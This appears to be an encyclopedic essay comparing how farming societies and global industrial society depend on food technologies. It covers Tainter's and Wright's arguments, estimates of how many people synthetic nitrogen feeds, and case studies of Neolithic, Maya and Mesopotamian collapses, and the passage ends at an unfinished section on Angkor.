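# Dependence on fragile technological infrastructure: agricultural collapse and global industrial society compared

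## The argument that a global industrial society can only fail as a whole

Societal collapse is the rapid and lasting breakdown of a society's political and economic order. Archaeologists and historians know it mainly from farming societies, such as the Western Roman Empire, the Maya cities of the Central American lowlands, and the Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean. Those collapses could be terrible for the people living through them, but the damage was confined to a region, so the abandonment of the Maya cities did not cause hunger in China.

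Industrial society leaves fewer places outside it than agricultural societies did. More than eight billion people now rely on manufactured fertiliser, diesel fuel and long-distance shipping for much of their food, and the factories, ports and power stations behind that food depend on one another across borders. Since the 1980s, several writers have concluded that such a society can no longer collapse one part at a time. David Manheim later called a closely related idea the "fragile world hypothesis".

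The argument has no canonical statement. Taken apart, it has six premises:

1. Populations grow until they cannot live without the technology that feeds them.
2. Such technologies sometimes fail.
3. When farming failed in the past, the damage stayed within a region, because farming societies were largely separate from one another.
4. Industry has removed much of that separation.
5. In a connected system, a failure in one part can spread to the whole.
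6. If the whole fails, no unaffected outside remains to send help, so losses would be greater and recovery harder.

Anyone who grants all six has to accept that a worldwide failure is possible and would be worse than any regional one. But the six don't show that global industrial society can fail only as a whole, because a connected world might lose one country at a time while the others sent grain. That conclusion requires a further reason why partial collapse has become impossible, and the American archaeologist Joseph Tainter supplied one.

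### Why a single state would no longer collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) explained ancient collapses by diminishing returns, meaning that each new layer of officials, soldiers and specialists eventually benefits a society less than the last. In the closing pages he wrote that "the world today is full", because complex societies occupy every part of the globe except the most desolate. He thought this changed what happens to a weak society.

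That claim rests on a historical rule from Tainter's *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies* that a society can collapse only in a power vacuum. If a failing state has a strong rival next to it, the rival takes over the territory, and the inhabitants change rulers without losing their institutions. Byzantium shrank for centuries but never collapsed in Tainter's sense, because its competitors took over whatever it lost. The Western Roman Empire collapsed because it had no such neighbour.

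The Maya cities and the Mycenaean palace states of Bronze Age Greece, by contrast, were what Tainter called peer polities, states of roughly equal strength that compete with one another. Each had to match its neighbours' spending on war and administration, however little it got in return, because any state that dropped out risked conquest. They became exhausted together, and no outside power was both near enough and strong enough to take them over, so the whole cluster collapsed within decades.

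Tainter saw modern states as a cluster of this kind covering the planet. When a government can no longer meet its costs, a neighbour or larger state may absorb it, or a dominant power or international lender may pay its bills. Otherwise, its own population keeps paying, however poor the return. Each of these outcomes keeps the individual state from collapsing, but a bail-out lowers the world's overall return on its investment in complexity, and the strain builds up across the entire cluster. Tainter therefore concluded, "Collapse, if and when it comes again, will this time be global." He did not think it was near. He thought the major powers could finance diminishing returns well into the future, and he wanted them to use that time to find a new source of energy.

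In this account, the states hold one another up until none of them can, and contagion plays almost no part. Later defenders of the argument usually describe a failure that spreads through the links between states. Davies (2024), for example, argues in *From Regions to the World* that several separate civilisations have merged over the past two and a half centuries into one "system of systems", so that a crisis in it would be a single crisis. He expects such crises to be less likely than the old regional ones but much more severe, with recovery improbable if one ends in collapse.

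### Nowhere left to move to

In *A Short History of Progress*, the Canadian writer Ronald Wright (2004) uses evidence about soil and water to reach a conclusion about global society. He compares civilisation to a great ship and adds that "it is also the only one left". His central idea is the progress trap, a chain of successes that leads to disaster once it reaches a certain scale. Stone Age hunters improved their weapons until they killed game faster than it could breed, and most of the survivors became farmers. Farming then became a trap too, because population grows until it reaches the limit of the food supply. Evans (2013), in *Humanity*, a review of the book, quotes Wright on why people can no longer retreat from this dependence: "as we climbed the ladder of progress, we kicked out the rungs below".

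Wright argues that civilisation survived earlier progress traps because there was spare land. Looking back on the book in *Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?*, Wright (2019) wrote that the old setbacks "were local" and that civilisation often carried on by moving from exhausted land to land with untapped potential. About 200 million people were alive at the height of the Roman Empire, compared with nearly eight billion when he wrote. For Wright, the modern world lacks fresh land, whereas for Tainter it lacks a power vacuum. Wright is also more tentative than his imagery suggests. He asked whether worldwide civilisation might be the greatest progress trap, and he thought that wise action could still steer it clear. His history is also open to dispute. Evans, a sympathetic reader, left it to experts to judge whether Rome fell by exhausting its land.

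The geographer Jared Diamond is the most cautious of the three. In *Collapse* (2005, revised 2011), he listed globalisation both among the things that make modern societies safer than past ones and among those that endanger them. His example of the danger is that "a collapse even in remote Somalia affects the U.S. and Europe". One of the five factors in his general scheme is the loss of a friendly trade partner. If a supplier weakens for any reason, the societies that import from it may weaken too. But the isolation that kept past societies' troubles from spreading also kept out help, and many had no way to bring in surplus food from places with a different climate.

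Easter Island is Diamond's extreme case of that isolation, and he compared it to the whole planet. The American Institute for Economic Research quotes him calling its fall "a metaphor, a worst-case scenario, for what may lie ahead of us". *The Engine of Eco Collapse*, a review of his book, quotes his line "For the first time in history, we face the risk of global decline." "Decline" is a weaker word than Tainter's "disintegrate", and it fits the prologue, where Diamond judged an apocalyptic collapse of industrial civilisation much less likely than a future of significantly lower living standards and chronically higher risks.

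Diamond and Tainter also disagree about a matter of fact. Tainter wrote that if any national government disintegrated, another state would absorb its people and territory. Diamond counts Somalia and Rwanda among collapses that have already happened. Somalia's central government fell in 1991. Foreign troops and food aid arrived, but no neighbour annexed the country, and it went about two decades without a working national government. Tainter could reply that his definition of collapse covers only levels of complexity that have lasted more than one or two generations, and Somalia had been independent for only 31 years. That may be a reason not to count Somalia as a collapse, but it is a weaker defence of his prediction that another state would absorb the country.

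The main difficulty with this argument is that the same links that could spread a failure also let neighbours send relief. An article from Utah State University on Tainter's later views describes both possibilities, support for neighbours in crisis or total global collapse, and quotes him as saying that humanity "tends to muddle through". Which one prevails probably depends on the size of the failure and on what the links carry, so the outcome cannot be predicted from interconnection alone.

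### What counts as a collapse

Tainter defined collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". In *Theories and Models*, Roman (2023) explains that complexity here means social ranks, specialised occupations, central control over political and economic life, and the rule of law. "Rapid" means within a few decades. The end of Charlemagne's empire does not qualify as a collapse because the empire had not lasted long enough to count as established.

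Diamond defines collapse more broadly, as a drastic fall in "human population size and/or political/economic/social complexity" that is both widespread and long-lasting. By Davies's figures, the Black Death killed about 40 percent of Europe's people in four years, yet he classes the outcome as a transformation of European society, which survived. Because of Diamond's "and/or", the deaths alone could make it a collapse under his definition, though not under Tainter's. Diamond uses a still looser definition in a teaching video, the OER Project's *Collapse*, where a big and lasting fall in living standards over a large area is enough, so a long enough economic depression might qualify.

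Tainter and Diamond also differ on timing, since Tainter's definition of collapse requires complexity to be lost quickly and Diamond's requires the loss to last a long time. Davies, who builds on Tainter, says that terminal crises typically take at least seventy years and often two centuries, which would count as decline under Tainter's definition. The most useful definition combines the two, so that collapse means a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political and economic complexity, often but not always with a fall in population.

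That wording rightly keeps the number of deaths as a separate question, because writers on the subject often conflate three outcomes: political breakdown, in which a state stops governing; mass death, in which a large share of the population dies; and extinction, in which no human being survives. Historically, breakdown and death have been only loosely linked. Tainter thought the link between the Maya collapse and the loss of Maya population unclear, since the two may not have coincided and some of the missing people may have emigrated. At Cahokia, a large Native American centre on the Mississippi, the population peaked around 1150 and fell for some 250 years before the final collapse. Some people even gain from a breakdown. *The people's history of collapse*, an essay on Luke Kemp's work, mentions the end of slavery for many of the poor.

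Tainter made one large exception for people who have neither the opportunity nor the ability to produce their own food, for whom collapse is clearly a disaster. In highly industrialised societies, much of the population depends on others for food in this way, so he expected political collapse there to cause "overwhelming loss of life".

Human extinction would require more than the collapse of global industrial society. Norse Greenland lost every inhabitant to hunger, violence or emigration, but the Greenland Inuit survived. When Wright wrote about human extinction in 2019, he added nuclear war to explain how it could happen. According to the review that quotes Diamond on "global decline", he also warned that the survival of the species is at risk, a much stronger claim than the lower living standards he thought likely.

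### Other terms

A population depends on a technology if, without it, the population could not feed itself at its present size. A town therefore depends on its grain deliveries but not on its street lighting, because losing the lighting would only be inconvenient. Critical infrastructure means the systems that other systems need in order to work, such as electricity, fuel, transport, communications and water.

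A system is fragile if larger shocks do disproportionately more damage. A country that loses five times as much output in a two-month fuel shortage as in a one-month shortage is fragile to fuel shortages over that range, because doubling the shock more than doubles the loss. Diamond uses "fragility" more loosely, to mean how easily soils or forests are damaged, and uses "resilience" for their capacity to recover. A system is "robust yet fragile" if it absorbs common small shocks well but rare large ones badly. An observer can therefore infer little from years of good performance about how such a system will handle a large shock.

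Systemic risk is the risk that the failure of one part brings down much of the whole through the links between parts. This usually happens through a cascading failure, in which each failure causes the next. For example, a power cut stops the fuel pumps, so lorries can't run and shops empty. In a common-cause failure, one cause produces several failures at once, and none of them triggers another. Davies describes rare episodes in which civilisations with little contact entered crisis at about the same time because of one natural event. Cutting trade links might have limited a cascade, but it would not have protected anyone from a volcanic winter and would have stopped any relief from getting through.

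A chokepoint is a place, firm or product through which a large share of a supply must pass. A breadbasket is a region that grows a large share of the world's staple crops. Global catastrophic infrastructure loss is the extreme case, a worldwide and lasting failure of electricity and the industry that depends on it.

### What would count against the argument

The claim that industrial society can fail *only* as a whole is the easiest part of the argument to refute. One counterexample would be enough, in which a modern state lost its institutions and no other state absorbed or rescued it, but the rest of the world kept functioning. Somalia is a possible example. The argument's six premises are harder to refute, and each has to be tested against a different kind of evidence.

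1. On dependence, the evidence to look for is populations that stayed well below what their food technology could support, or that gave up such a technology and kept their numbers.

2. Hardly anyone denies that food technologies sometimes fail. The premise would lose most of its force, though, if failures regularly came on slowly enough for people to bring in a substitute before their stocks ran out.

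3. The premise about containment has two halves, and either could be wrong. Old harvest failures may have crossed regions more often than the argument allows. Or they may have stayed local for reasons unrelated to separation, for instance because bad weather seldom struck everywhere at once. If trading regions came through bad harvests better than isolated ones did, then separation protected outsiders at the expense of the people inside.

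4. Large trade flows do not prove that separation has gone, since a country may import a great deal that it could replace at home. Evidence against the premise would be countries that could keep growing food, making fertiliser and running their power grids with their borders closed.

5. One cascade that stopped early proves little, because the premise is only that failures *can* spread to the whole. More telling would be a brake, such as stocks, spare capacity or switches that isolate a damaged section, that has gone on working as failures grew larger.

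6. Against the last premise, one would want to find places likely to keep both food and some industry through a worldwide failure, with enough to spare for others. Past societies that rebuilt without outside help would weaken it too, though less, because most of their people already knew how to farm.

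## How societies come to depend on a food technology they cannot give up

A population can adopt a new way of producing food and only later, by small steps, come to depend on it. Suppose foragers in a valley start to plant barley. The barley yields more food per hectare than the wild plants did, so more children survive, or mothers have them closer together, and the population grows. After some generations, fields cover the old hunting grounds, and few people remember which wild roots are safe to eat. By then the valley holds more people than foraging could feed, and many of them would starve if they gave up barley.

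Two numbers are enough to state the condition. Let N be the size of the population and K0 the number of people the older technology could feed. The population depends on the new technology when

N > K0

If the older method could feed K0 people in a population of N, the share it could not feed is 1 − K0/N. In a valley of 1,000 people that could feed 100 foragers, that share is 90 percent, or 900 people. The share describes the population as a whole, so no particular person belongs to the 900.

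A society depends on a new food technology once its population exceeds the number the older method could feed. The population may still be well below the new limit, with plenty of food to spare. The number the older method could feed falls as people clear wild land and forget skills, and rises if they improve that method. David Manheim calls this kind of lock-in path dependence, meaning that early choices narrow later ones.

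### How far farming raised the ceiling

Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated worldwide K0 for foraging with a computer model that simulates plants, game and the hours people spend hunting and gathering. The simulated population settled at 17 million. Earlier estimates based on the densities of recent foragers range from 7 to 12 million, and estimates of the actual population before farming range from 1 to 20 million. The model's figure may be too high for the distant past because the model is calibrated to recent foragers, who had better tools, but it also leaves out fishing, which would raise the figure. With a ceiling of 17 million, foraging could have fed fewer than one in ten of the 200 million people alive at the height of the Roman Empire.

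Regional figures show that the Near East had crossed the threshold by around 6500 BCE. In *Tracing long-term demographic changes*, Müller and Diachenko (2019) pooled archaeologists' estimates of population density and put farmers there at about 5.5 people per square kilometre and foragers at 0.31, an eighteenfold difference. The average density across the whole region, including land that foragers still used, was about 1.7, well above the foraging level. *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, a simulation of farming's spread into Europe, uses a similar ratio of twenty to one, taken from studies of living peoples.

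Europe's first farmers were much sparser. Müller and Diachenko estimate about 0.5 people per square kilometre in the south-east around 6500 BCE, rising to between 1.0 and 1.3 over the next two thousand years. *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* uses 0.6 for the first farmers of central Europe. The matching figure for European foragers is only 0.002, which would imply an enormous gap, but it comes from a study of northern Europe and is probably too low to be an upper limit for the whole continent.

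### Whether farming was a mistake

In a 1987 essay, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, Jared Diamond argued that farming had made most people worse off. He cited skeletons from Greece and Turkey, where men's average height fell from about 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the ice age to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BCE. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, skeletons from after the switch to maize had far more tooth-enamel defects and signs of anaemia than earlier ones. Diamond argued that farming spread anyway because it fed more people per square mile, and large groups of badly nourished farmers could drive out small groups of healthy hunters.

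Later work supports much of this. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review of how adults came to digest milk, most studies since the 1980s have found that people became shorter when farming arrived, though a few have found no change or a small rise in height. The review attributes the decline to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and infections that spread in permanent settlements. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites a study of the Nile basin in which the frequency of enamel defects, which record interrupted growth in childhood, rose from about 40 to 70 percent.

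Height is an awkward measure, though, because farmers often arrived as migrants with different ancestry. A team led by Stephanie Marciniak and George Perry corrected for this by combining bone lengths with ancient DNA, and Archaeology Magazine reports that early farmers in some parts of Europe were still about 1.5 inches shorter than the foragers before them. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock's *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found stunted growth among early farmers, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. A comparison of 3,507 skeletons, described in Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023), found that bodies grew larger in some regions where people took up dairying.

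Hardship may not be the only cause of small bodies. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, found that populations grew while bodies became smaller. It suggests that farming women put energy into more frequent pregnancies at the expense of their own growth, which would explain how populations could grow while individuals did worse. Diamond's case therefore holds for many early farming populations but is too sweeping a claim about farming in general.

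In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott blamed states rather than crops. He pointed out that settled villages and domesticated grain existed in Mesopotamia for some four thousand years before the first lasting states. Grain suited tax collectors because it ripens above ground at a predictable time and is easy to measure and store. Early states brought in captives as labour and struggled to stop their subjects from running away. If people had to be kept in place by force, some of them must have had somewhere else to go. This is consistent with the density figures, because a few families could live in the marshes even if the marshes could never support everyone.

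In some regions, people took thousands of years to come to depend on farming, which is the best argument against the idea that it was a trap they fell into. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes places where people first domesticated crops, and the transition was drawn out, from places where migrating farmers brought it abruptly. According to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, the earliest evidence of crops in South Asia is about 8,500 years old, but food production became the main way of life only about 4,000 years ago in the fertile north, and later in the south.

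Many groups spent that time both farming and foraging. *Child dietary patterns in Homo sapiens evolution* reports that people in what is now Alabama and Mississippi who combined foraging with small gardens had more varied diets and better health than the maize farmers who came after them. The Agta of the Philippines and the Tsimane of Bolivia still mix farming with foraging. A mixed economy keeps the old skills in use and some of the wild land intact, which keeps K0 up.

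Some farming peoples did return to foraging or hunting. *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (Diamond, 1997) describes the Moriori, descendants of Polynesian farmers who settled the Chatham Islands east of New Zealand. Their tropical crops would not grow there, so they lived by foraging, at a population of about 2,000. The Cheyenne of North America gave up most of their maize farming in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries to hunt bison on horseback. The Moriori could live this way because their population stayed within what foraging on the islands could support, and the Cheyenne could because horses raised the number of people whom hunting on the plains could feed. A dense farming population without new land or a new animal such as the horse could not make the same change.

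### How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

Crops need nitrogen to make protein, but they can't use the form that makes up most of the air. Before the twentieth century, farmers supplied it through manure, crop waste and legumes such as clover and beans, whose roots host bacteria that capture nitrogen from the air. Smil (2002) calculated in *Nitrogen and food production* that even the most intensive use of these methods could supply no more than 120 to 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year. Chinese farms in the early twentieth century averaged about 50 kilograms and fed some 5.5 people per hectare on a diet made up almost entirely of plants. By about 2000, China was applying almost 200 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen per hectare and feeding more than 10 people from the same area.

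The Haber-Bosch process removed the limit by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the raw material of nitrogen fertiliser. The reaction takes place over an iron catalyst at high pressure and temperature. The German chemist Fritz Haber discovered it, and his compatriot Carl Bosch had it running on an industrial scale by 1913.

Smil estimated this dependence by tracing the sources of nitrogen in human food. In the mid-1990s, synthetic fertiliser supplied 78 million of the roughly 170 million tonnes of nitrogen reaching the world's cropland, or close to half. Crops supplied about 85 percent of the nitrogen in human food, directly or through animals that ate them, and the rest came from pasture and fish. Multiplying the two shares, Smil concluded that synthetic fertiliser provided the means of survival for about 40 percent of humanity.

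*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that 44 percent of the world's people in 2000, and 48 percent in 2008, could not have been fed without synthetic nitrogen. It also estimates that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. It assumes that other improvements, without extra nitrogen, would have raised productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000. Adding 20 percent to 1.9 gives 2.3 people per hectare, or 53 percent of the 2008 figure, which leaves 47 percent for fertiliser, close to the paper's result. That result depends heavily on the 20 percent assumption. If better seeds and machines alone would have added 50 percent, the same calculation attributes only about a third to synthetic nitrogen.

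The figure in use today is mostly the 2008 one carried forward. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) holds the share at 48 percent for every later year, which comes to almost four billion people now. A later estimate by Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli, 3.8 billion for 2019, gives it some support.

All these estimates simplify what would happen if the fertiliser disappeared. Smil's balance counts manure as a separate source of nitrogen, although much of that nitrogen originally came from fertiliser. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) explains that farmers can keep today's large herds, and collect their manure, only because fertiliser helped to grow the feed. Without fertiliser, there would be less manure too, so the true dependence is larger than 40 percent.

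Legumes could replace some synthetic nitrogen, but they need land. *Upper limits to sustainable organic wheat yields* estimates that replacing the 83 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen used in 2000 would take about 500 million hectares of fodder legumes, or a third of the world's arable land. Some of that land now grows food for people.

Diet and waste account for some of the dependence on nitrogen fertiliser. Smil thought that rich countries, which used about 35 percent of the world's supply, could cut their use by half or even two-thirds and still eat adequately if they ate less meat and exported less. But he thought fertiliser made the difference between an adequate diet and malnutrition for at least a third of humanity, in the most populous countries. *Reducing human nitrogen use for food production* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) attributes more than half of the nitrogen used in food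 production to animal products. By Erisman and colleagues' figures, farms used roughly 100 million tonnes of Haber-Bosch nitrogen in 2005, but people ate only 17 million tonnes in crops, dairy and meat. Most of the rest leaked into air and water.

With enough changes of this kind, K0 might exceed the present population. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023), in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity*, modelled how many people the world's existing farmland could feed with organic fertiliser alone, and their estimates ranged from 3 to 14 billion. At present rates of nitrogen loss, the ceiling was 7.4 billion, fewer people than are alive now, even if no crops went to animals. To feed about 14 billion, crops would have to take up 70 percent of the nitrogen on cropland, up from 44 percent today, and farmers would have to recover 80 percent of the nitrogen in manure, up from 35 percent. The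 diet that fed the most people in that case still included some meat and milk, because grazing animals carry nutrients from pasture to cropland. If everyone went vegan, the ceiling dropped to 6.6 billion.

Other modellers disagree about how much of this is achievable. Resilience, a website on sustainability, compares two results. Pietro Barbieri and colleagues found that a fully organic world would produce 36 percent less food energy, mainly because of limited nitrogen, while Tiago Morais and colleagues found that organic farming could feed the world if enough supporting measures were in place. Much of the disagreement is about how thoroughly farms and diets could be reorganised. Nobody could reorganise them in one growing season, so the low estimates of K0 apply to a sudden loss of fertiliser. It is still unclear how much a planned change over several decades could achieve.

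### Fewer farmers

Smil also estimated how many people the farming methods of 1900 could feed on all of today's cropland. Those methods supported 1.6 billion people on 850 million hectares, so on 1,500 million they could feed about 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion including food from grazing and fisheries. At the richer average diet of the late 1990s, the total drops to 2.4 billion. The older methods therefore could not feed 60 to 70 percent of the more than eight billion people alive today. This share is higher than the 48 percent for fertiliser alone because the older methods also lack tractors and improved seeds.

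Farming without industrial inputs would also take far more farmers. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) notes that agricultural societies needed most of their people to produce food, and that fossil-fuelled machinery, fertiliser and pesticides let a shrinking fraction do it. The US Department of Agriculture puts the share of American workers in farming at 41 percent in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000. The International Labour Organization estimates that the worldwide share fell from roughly 44 percent in 1991 to about 26 percent in 2023. For a city of office workers to return to the farming of 1900, most of its people would have to move to the land and learn to farm, using tools and draught animals that nobody has kept in sufficient numbers.

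### How the two dependences differ

Farming took thousands of years to become indispensable in the regions that invented it. The first ammonia plant opened in 1913, and by 2000 synthetic nitrogen fed 44 percent of humanity. Most of the growth in its use came after 1950. Because the change was so fast, people in many places still remember the older methods, but societies have had little time to find out how the new system fails.

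Both farming and synthetic nitrogen are hard to give up. Foraging could feed at most about 17 million people, so no change of diet would let eight billion return to it. Farming without synthetic nitrogen could feed billions, and better management could raise that number. Dependence on synthetic nitrogen is therefore easier to undo in principle, given time. In a sudden failure, only the changes people could make before the next harvest would help.

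The number of essential inputs is a clearer difference. An early farmer needed seed, soil, water, labour and perhaps an ox, nearly all of which were within walking distance. An industrial farm needs the same things, with a tractor in place of the ox, plus fuel, pesticides, spare parts and fertiliser. Making the fertiliser takes further inputs, since the Haber-Bosch process runs mostly on natural gas or coal, as Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* notes. Each extra input that has no substitute adds another way for the harvest to fail. If a farm relies on five such inputs, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 5 percent.

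Knowledge of how to farm without industrial inputs is more widespread than one might infer from the workforce figures. A quarter of the world's workers still farm, and many of them, particularly in Africa, use little fertiliser or machinery. Foraging skills are much rarer. But most people who can farm without industrial inputs live far from the populations that depend on those inputs most. A skilled maize grower in Iowa who uses a satellite-guided tractor may never have worked with oxen.

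## How farming societies broke down

Farming societies were in danger whenever their crops, soil or water supply failed. In Neolithic Europe, the first farming populations grew quickly and then shrank. Maya farmers lost their summer rains, salt built up in the fields of southern Mesopotamia, and floods damaged the canals of Angkor in what is now Cambodia. In Ireland, a plant disease destroyed the potatoes that fed the poor. The link between failed crops and mass death is beyond doubt only for Ireland, because the older societies left no usable counts of their dead.

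### Boom and bust in Neolithic Europe

There are no population records for Europe's first farmers, so archaeologists estimate their numbers from radiocarbon dates. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate and isn't replaced after they die, so the amount left in a bone or charred seed shows roughly how old it is. A larger population leaves more bones, hearths and burnt grain. If archaeologists find and date a similar share of what each century left behind, the number of dates from each century should rise and fall with its population.

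In 2013, the archaeologist Stephen Shennan and colleagues applied this method to 7,944 dates from 12 regions of western Europe, spanning 8,000 to 4,000 years ago. No radiocarbon date is exact, so they turned each one into a spread of probabilities over calendar years. They merged dates from the same site unless more than 200 years separated them, so that a heavily studied village wouldn't be counted many times. Then they added up the probabilities for each region and compared the curve with 50,000 simulated curves for a population growing at a steady rate. They treated a peak or trough as a real boom or bust only if it was too large to be an accident of sampling.

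In ten of the twelve regions, the population boomed when farming arrived, then fell back to the long-term trend. In Scotland and Ireland, it fell well below the trend. Shennan and colleagues thought that most regions had at some point lost 30 to 60 percent of their people, a share similar to the Black Death's, though from far smaller populations.

A drop in the number of dates could also mean that people had moved away or begun to leave remains that survive less well. Ancient DNA can help distinguish these possibilities for a later decline, which *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* places between about 3350 and 2950 BCE in much of northern Europe. In *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 132 people in a communal tomb at Bury, north of Paris, which was used just before the decline and again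 some time after it. They found no relatives across the two periods, and more than 80 percent of the later group's ancestry traced back to Iberia. Around Bury, at least, most of the earlier population had gone, and pollen shows forest growing back in the region between 2900 and 2500 BCE.

It is much less clear why the earlier population disappeared. Plague bacteria turned up in only 4 percent of people from the earlier period at Bury (3 of 74), compared with 28 percent at one Swedish site, although survivors may have buried plague victims elsewhere. Climate doesn't explain the earlier population busts well either. Shennan and colleagues compared their population curves with seven climate records and found no match in most regions. Jutland, southern Sweden and the Danish islands have almost the same weather today, but the population of the islands followed a very different course from those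 of the other two.

Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023) used a simulation to test climate and war as explanations for population swings in *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*. They divided Europe into hexagons, each either empty or home to one village, and let the villages grow, split and send out settlers. When only the climate varied, population fell from peak to trough in about 200 years, even when the researchers strengthened the effect of the weather on harvests up to fourfold. In the radiocarbon data, the fall is larger and takes about 500 years. Adding war produced swings of roughly the right length and size. As the land filled up, settlers attacked occupied villages, some of the victors went on to attack others, and population fell until the fighting died down.

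The simulation shows that war could have caused the busts, but the researchers chose the rules for how fighting spread. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* links Europe's population cycles to climate, so the question is still open. If Kondor and colleagues are right, farming was an indirect cause, because it had filled the land with people. These village societies had no states, so the busts were population crashes, not political collapses.

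### Drought among the Maya and in the Akkadian empire

Between about 800 and 1000 CE, the Maya cities of the southern lowlands lost their kings and most of their people. The lowlands as a whole had supported as many as 16 million people, according to Tulane University's *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows*. The estimate comes from lidar, an aerial laser survey that reveals buildings under the forest. Live Science's *Maya civilization had 16 million people at peak, new study finds* reports that some of the same researchers had put the figure at 11 million in 2018. On either estimate, the decline must have affected millions, but nobody can yet tell how many died and how many moved away.

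The most precise evidence of drought comes from a stalagmite in north-west Yucatán. Dripping water added about a millimetre of calcite to it each year, in visible layers like tree rings. Wet-season rain normally contains less of the heavy isotope oxygen-18 than dry-season rain, but it contains more than usual when the wet season is poor. For *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (2025), James, Carolin and colleagues drilled about twelve samples from each layer, enough to identify every wet season and judge how dry it had been.

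Eight droughts struck the Maya between 871 and 1021 CE, and in each the wet season failed for at least three years running. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942. The dates could be off by six years, but the lengths are much more certain. Maize, beans and squash all fail in a drought of this kind. In colonial times, famines after failed maize harvests reduced the Maya population by an estimated 20 to 50 percent, and the longest drought in colonial records lasted only ten years.

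Neighbouring cities fared differently. Uxmal had no natural surface water and relied on cisterns and reservoirs. Its dated inscriptions span only 895 to 907, in the middle of a series of droughts, and its government probably ended around 950. Since its rulers were still putting up monuments after several years of failed rains, drought probably wore down their authority over decades. Chichén Itzá went through the same droughts but flourished until the late 900s, perhaps because it traded over long distances and collected tribute across much of northern Yucatán. It declined in the following century, during an even longer drought.

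The stalagmite's record starts in 871 CE, when the southern collapse was already under way, so it can't explain how that collapse began. The stalagmite also comes from the drier north, where some cities rose while those in the wetter south emptied. Other climate records differ on the timing. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies*, a study of a stalagmite from Belize, notes that in most of them the worst droughts fall between 700 and 900 CE.

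Gwinneth et al. (2025), in *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, tracked rainfall at Itzan, in the south-western lowlands, using hydrogen isotopes in leaf wax, and population using chemical traces of human faeces. They expected the population to fall as the climate dried. According to Biogeosciences' *New BG Letter* (2025), a summary from the journal that published the study, they found no strong sign of local drought and attributed the population decline to social, political or regional causes. Drought elsewhere could still have hurt Itzan by disrupting trade or driving refugees towards it.

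Drought is also the best-known explanation for the end of the Akkadian empire, which ruled much of Mesopotamia from about 2334 to 2154 BCE. In 1993, the archaeologist Harvey Weiss and colleagues reported that people had abandoned Tell Leilan, a city on the rain-fed plains of northern Syria, around 2200 BCE as the climate turned dry. They argued that the empire had lost its northern grain just as refugees were moving south. *Collapse and continuity*, which pools radiocarbon dates from the northern Fertile Crescent, finds that population fell rapidly from about 2250 BCE, after a period of unusually fast growth. But some northern towns, such as Tell Mozan, stayed inhabited. The dates are too imprecise to show whether the drought or the political breakdown came first, and nobody knows how many people died.

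### Salt in the fields of southern Mesopotamia

Southern Mesopotamia had too little rain for crops, so farmers watered their fields from the Tigris and Euphrates. River water contains a little dissolved salt, which stays in the soil when the water evaporates. Irrigation without good drainage also raises the water table, and once groundwater is near the surface, the soil draws it and its salt up to the roots. Rain or extra irrigation can wash the salt back down. Leaving a field fallow also helps, because wild plants dry out the subsoil and keep the salt from rising.

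Jacobsen and Adams argued in *Salt and silt in ancient Mesopotamian agriculture* (1958) that the build-up of salt in irrigated fields helped break up the civilisations of the south. The evidence comes from clay tablets on which officials recorded harvests, and Altaweel collects the main figures in *Simulating the Effects of Salinization on Irrigation Agriculture in Southern Mesopotamia*. Fields at Lagash yielded about 2,537 litres of grain per hectare around 2400 BCE but only 1,460 around 2100 BCE, a fall of 42 percent. At Larsa, the average around 1700 BCE was 897 litres. Farmers were also replacing wheat with barley, which tolerates more salt. Emmer, an early kind of wheat, fell from 15 percent of the crop around 2350 BCE to 1.7 percent three centuries later, while barley rose from 80 to almost 98 percent.

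In *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture*, Powell (1985) replied that farmers knew how to flush salt out of the soil and may have kept it under control. The yields are weaker evidence than they seem, because the lowest figure comes from a different city and historians don't know what a normal harvest was. Farmers might also have preferred barley for reasons other than salt. Even so, people who had irrigated the same plain for thousands of years could have understood salt and still lacked the drainage to remove it.

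Altaweel's simulation of fields around Nippur and Uruk supports part of each position. Resting and flushing the fields kept salt levels down, but salt could still become a major limit on farming. This depended partly on how long farmers could leave land idle.

Settlement in the south shrank for about 500 years after 2000 BCE, and political power moved north towards Babylon. Archaeologists measure that decline by the area of occupied towns, which is not a reliable measure of population. If salt caused the decline, it did so over many generations, so farmers had time to change crops, rest their land or leave. Salt might have weakened the southern cities, but it can't explain the timing of sudden events such as the fall of Ur around 2004 BCE to an army from Elam, in what is now Iran.

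### The canals of Angkor

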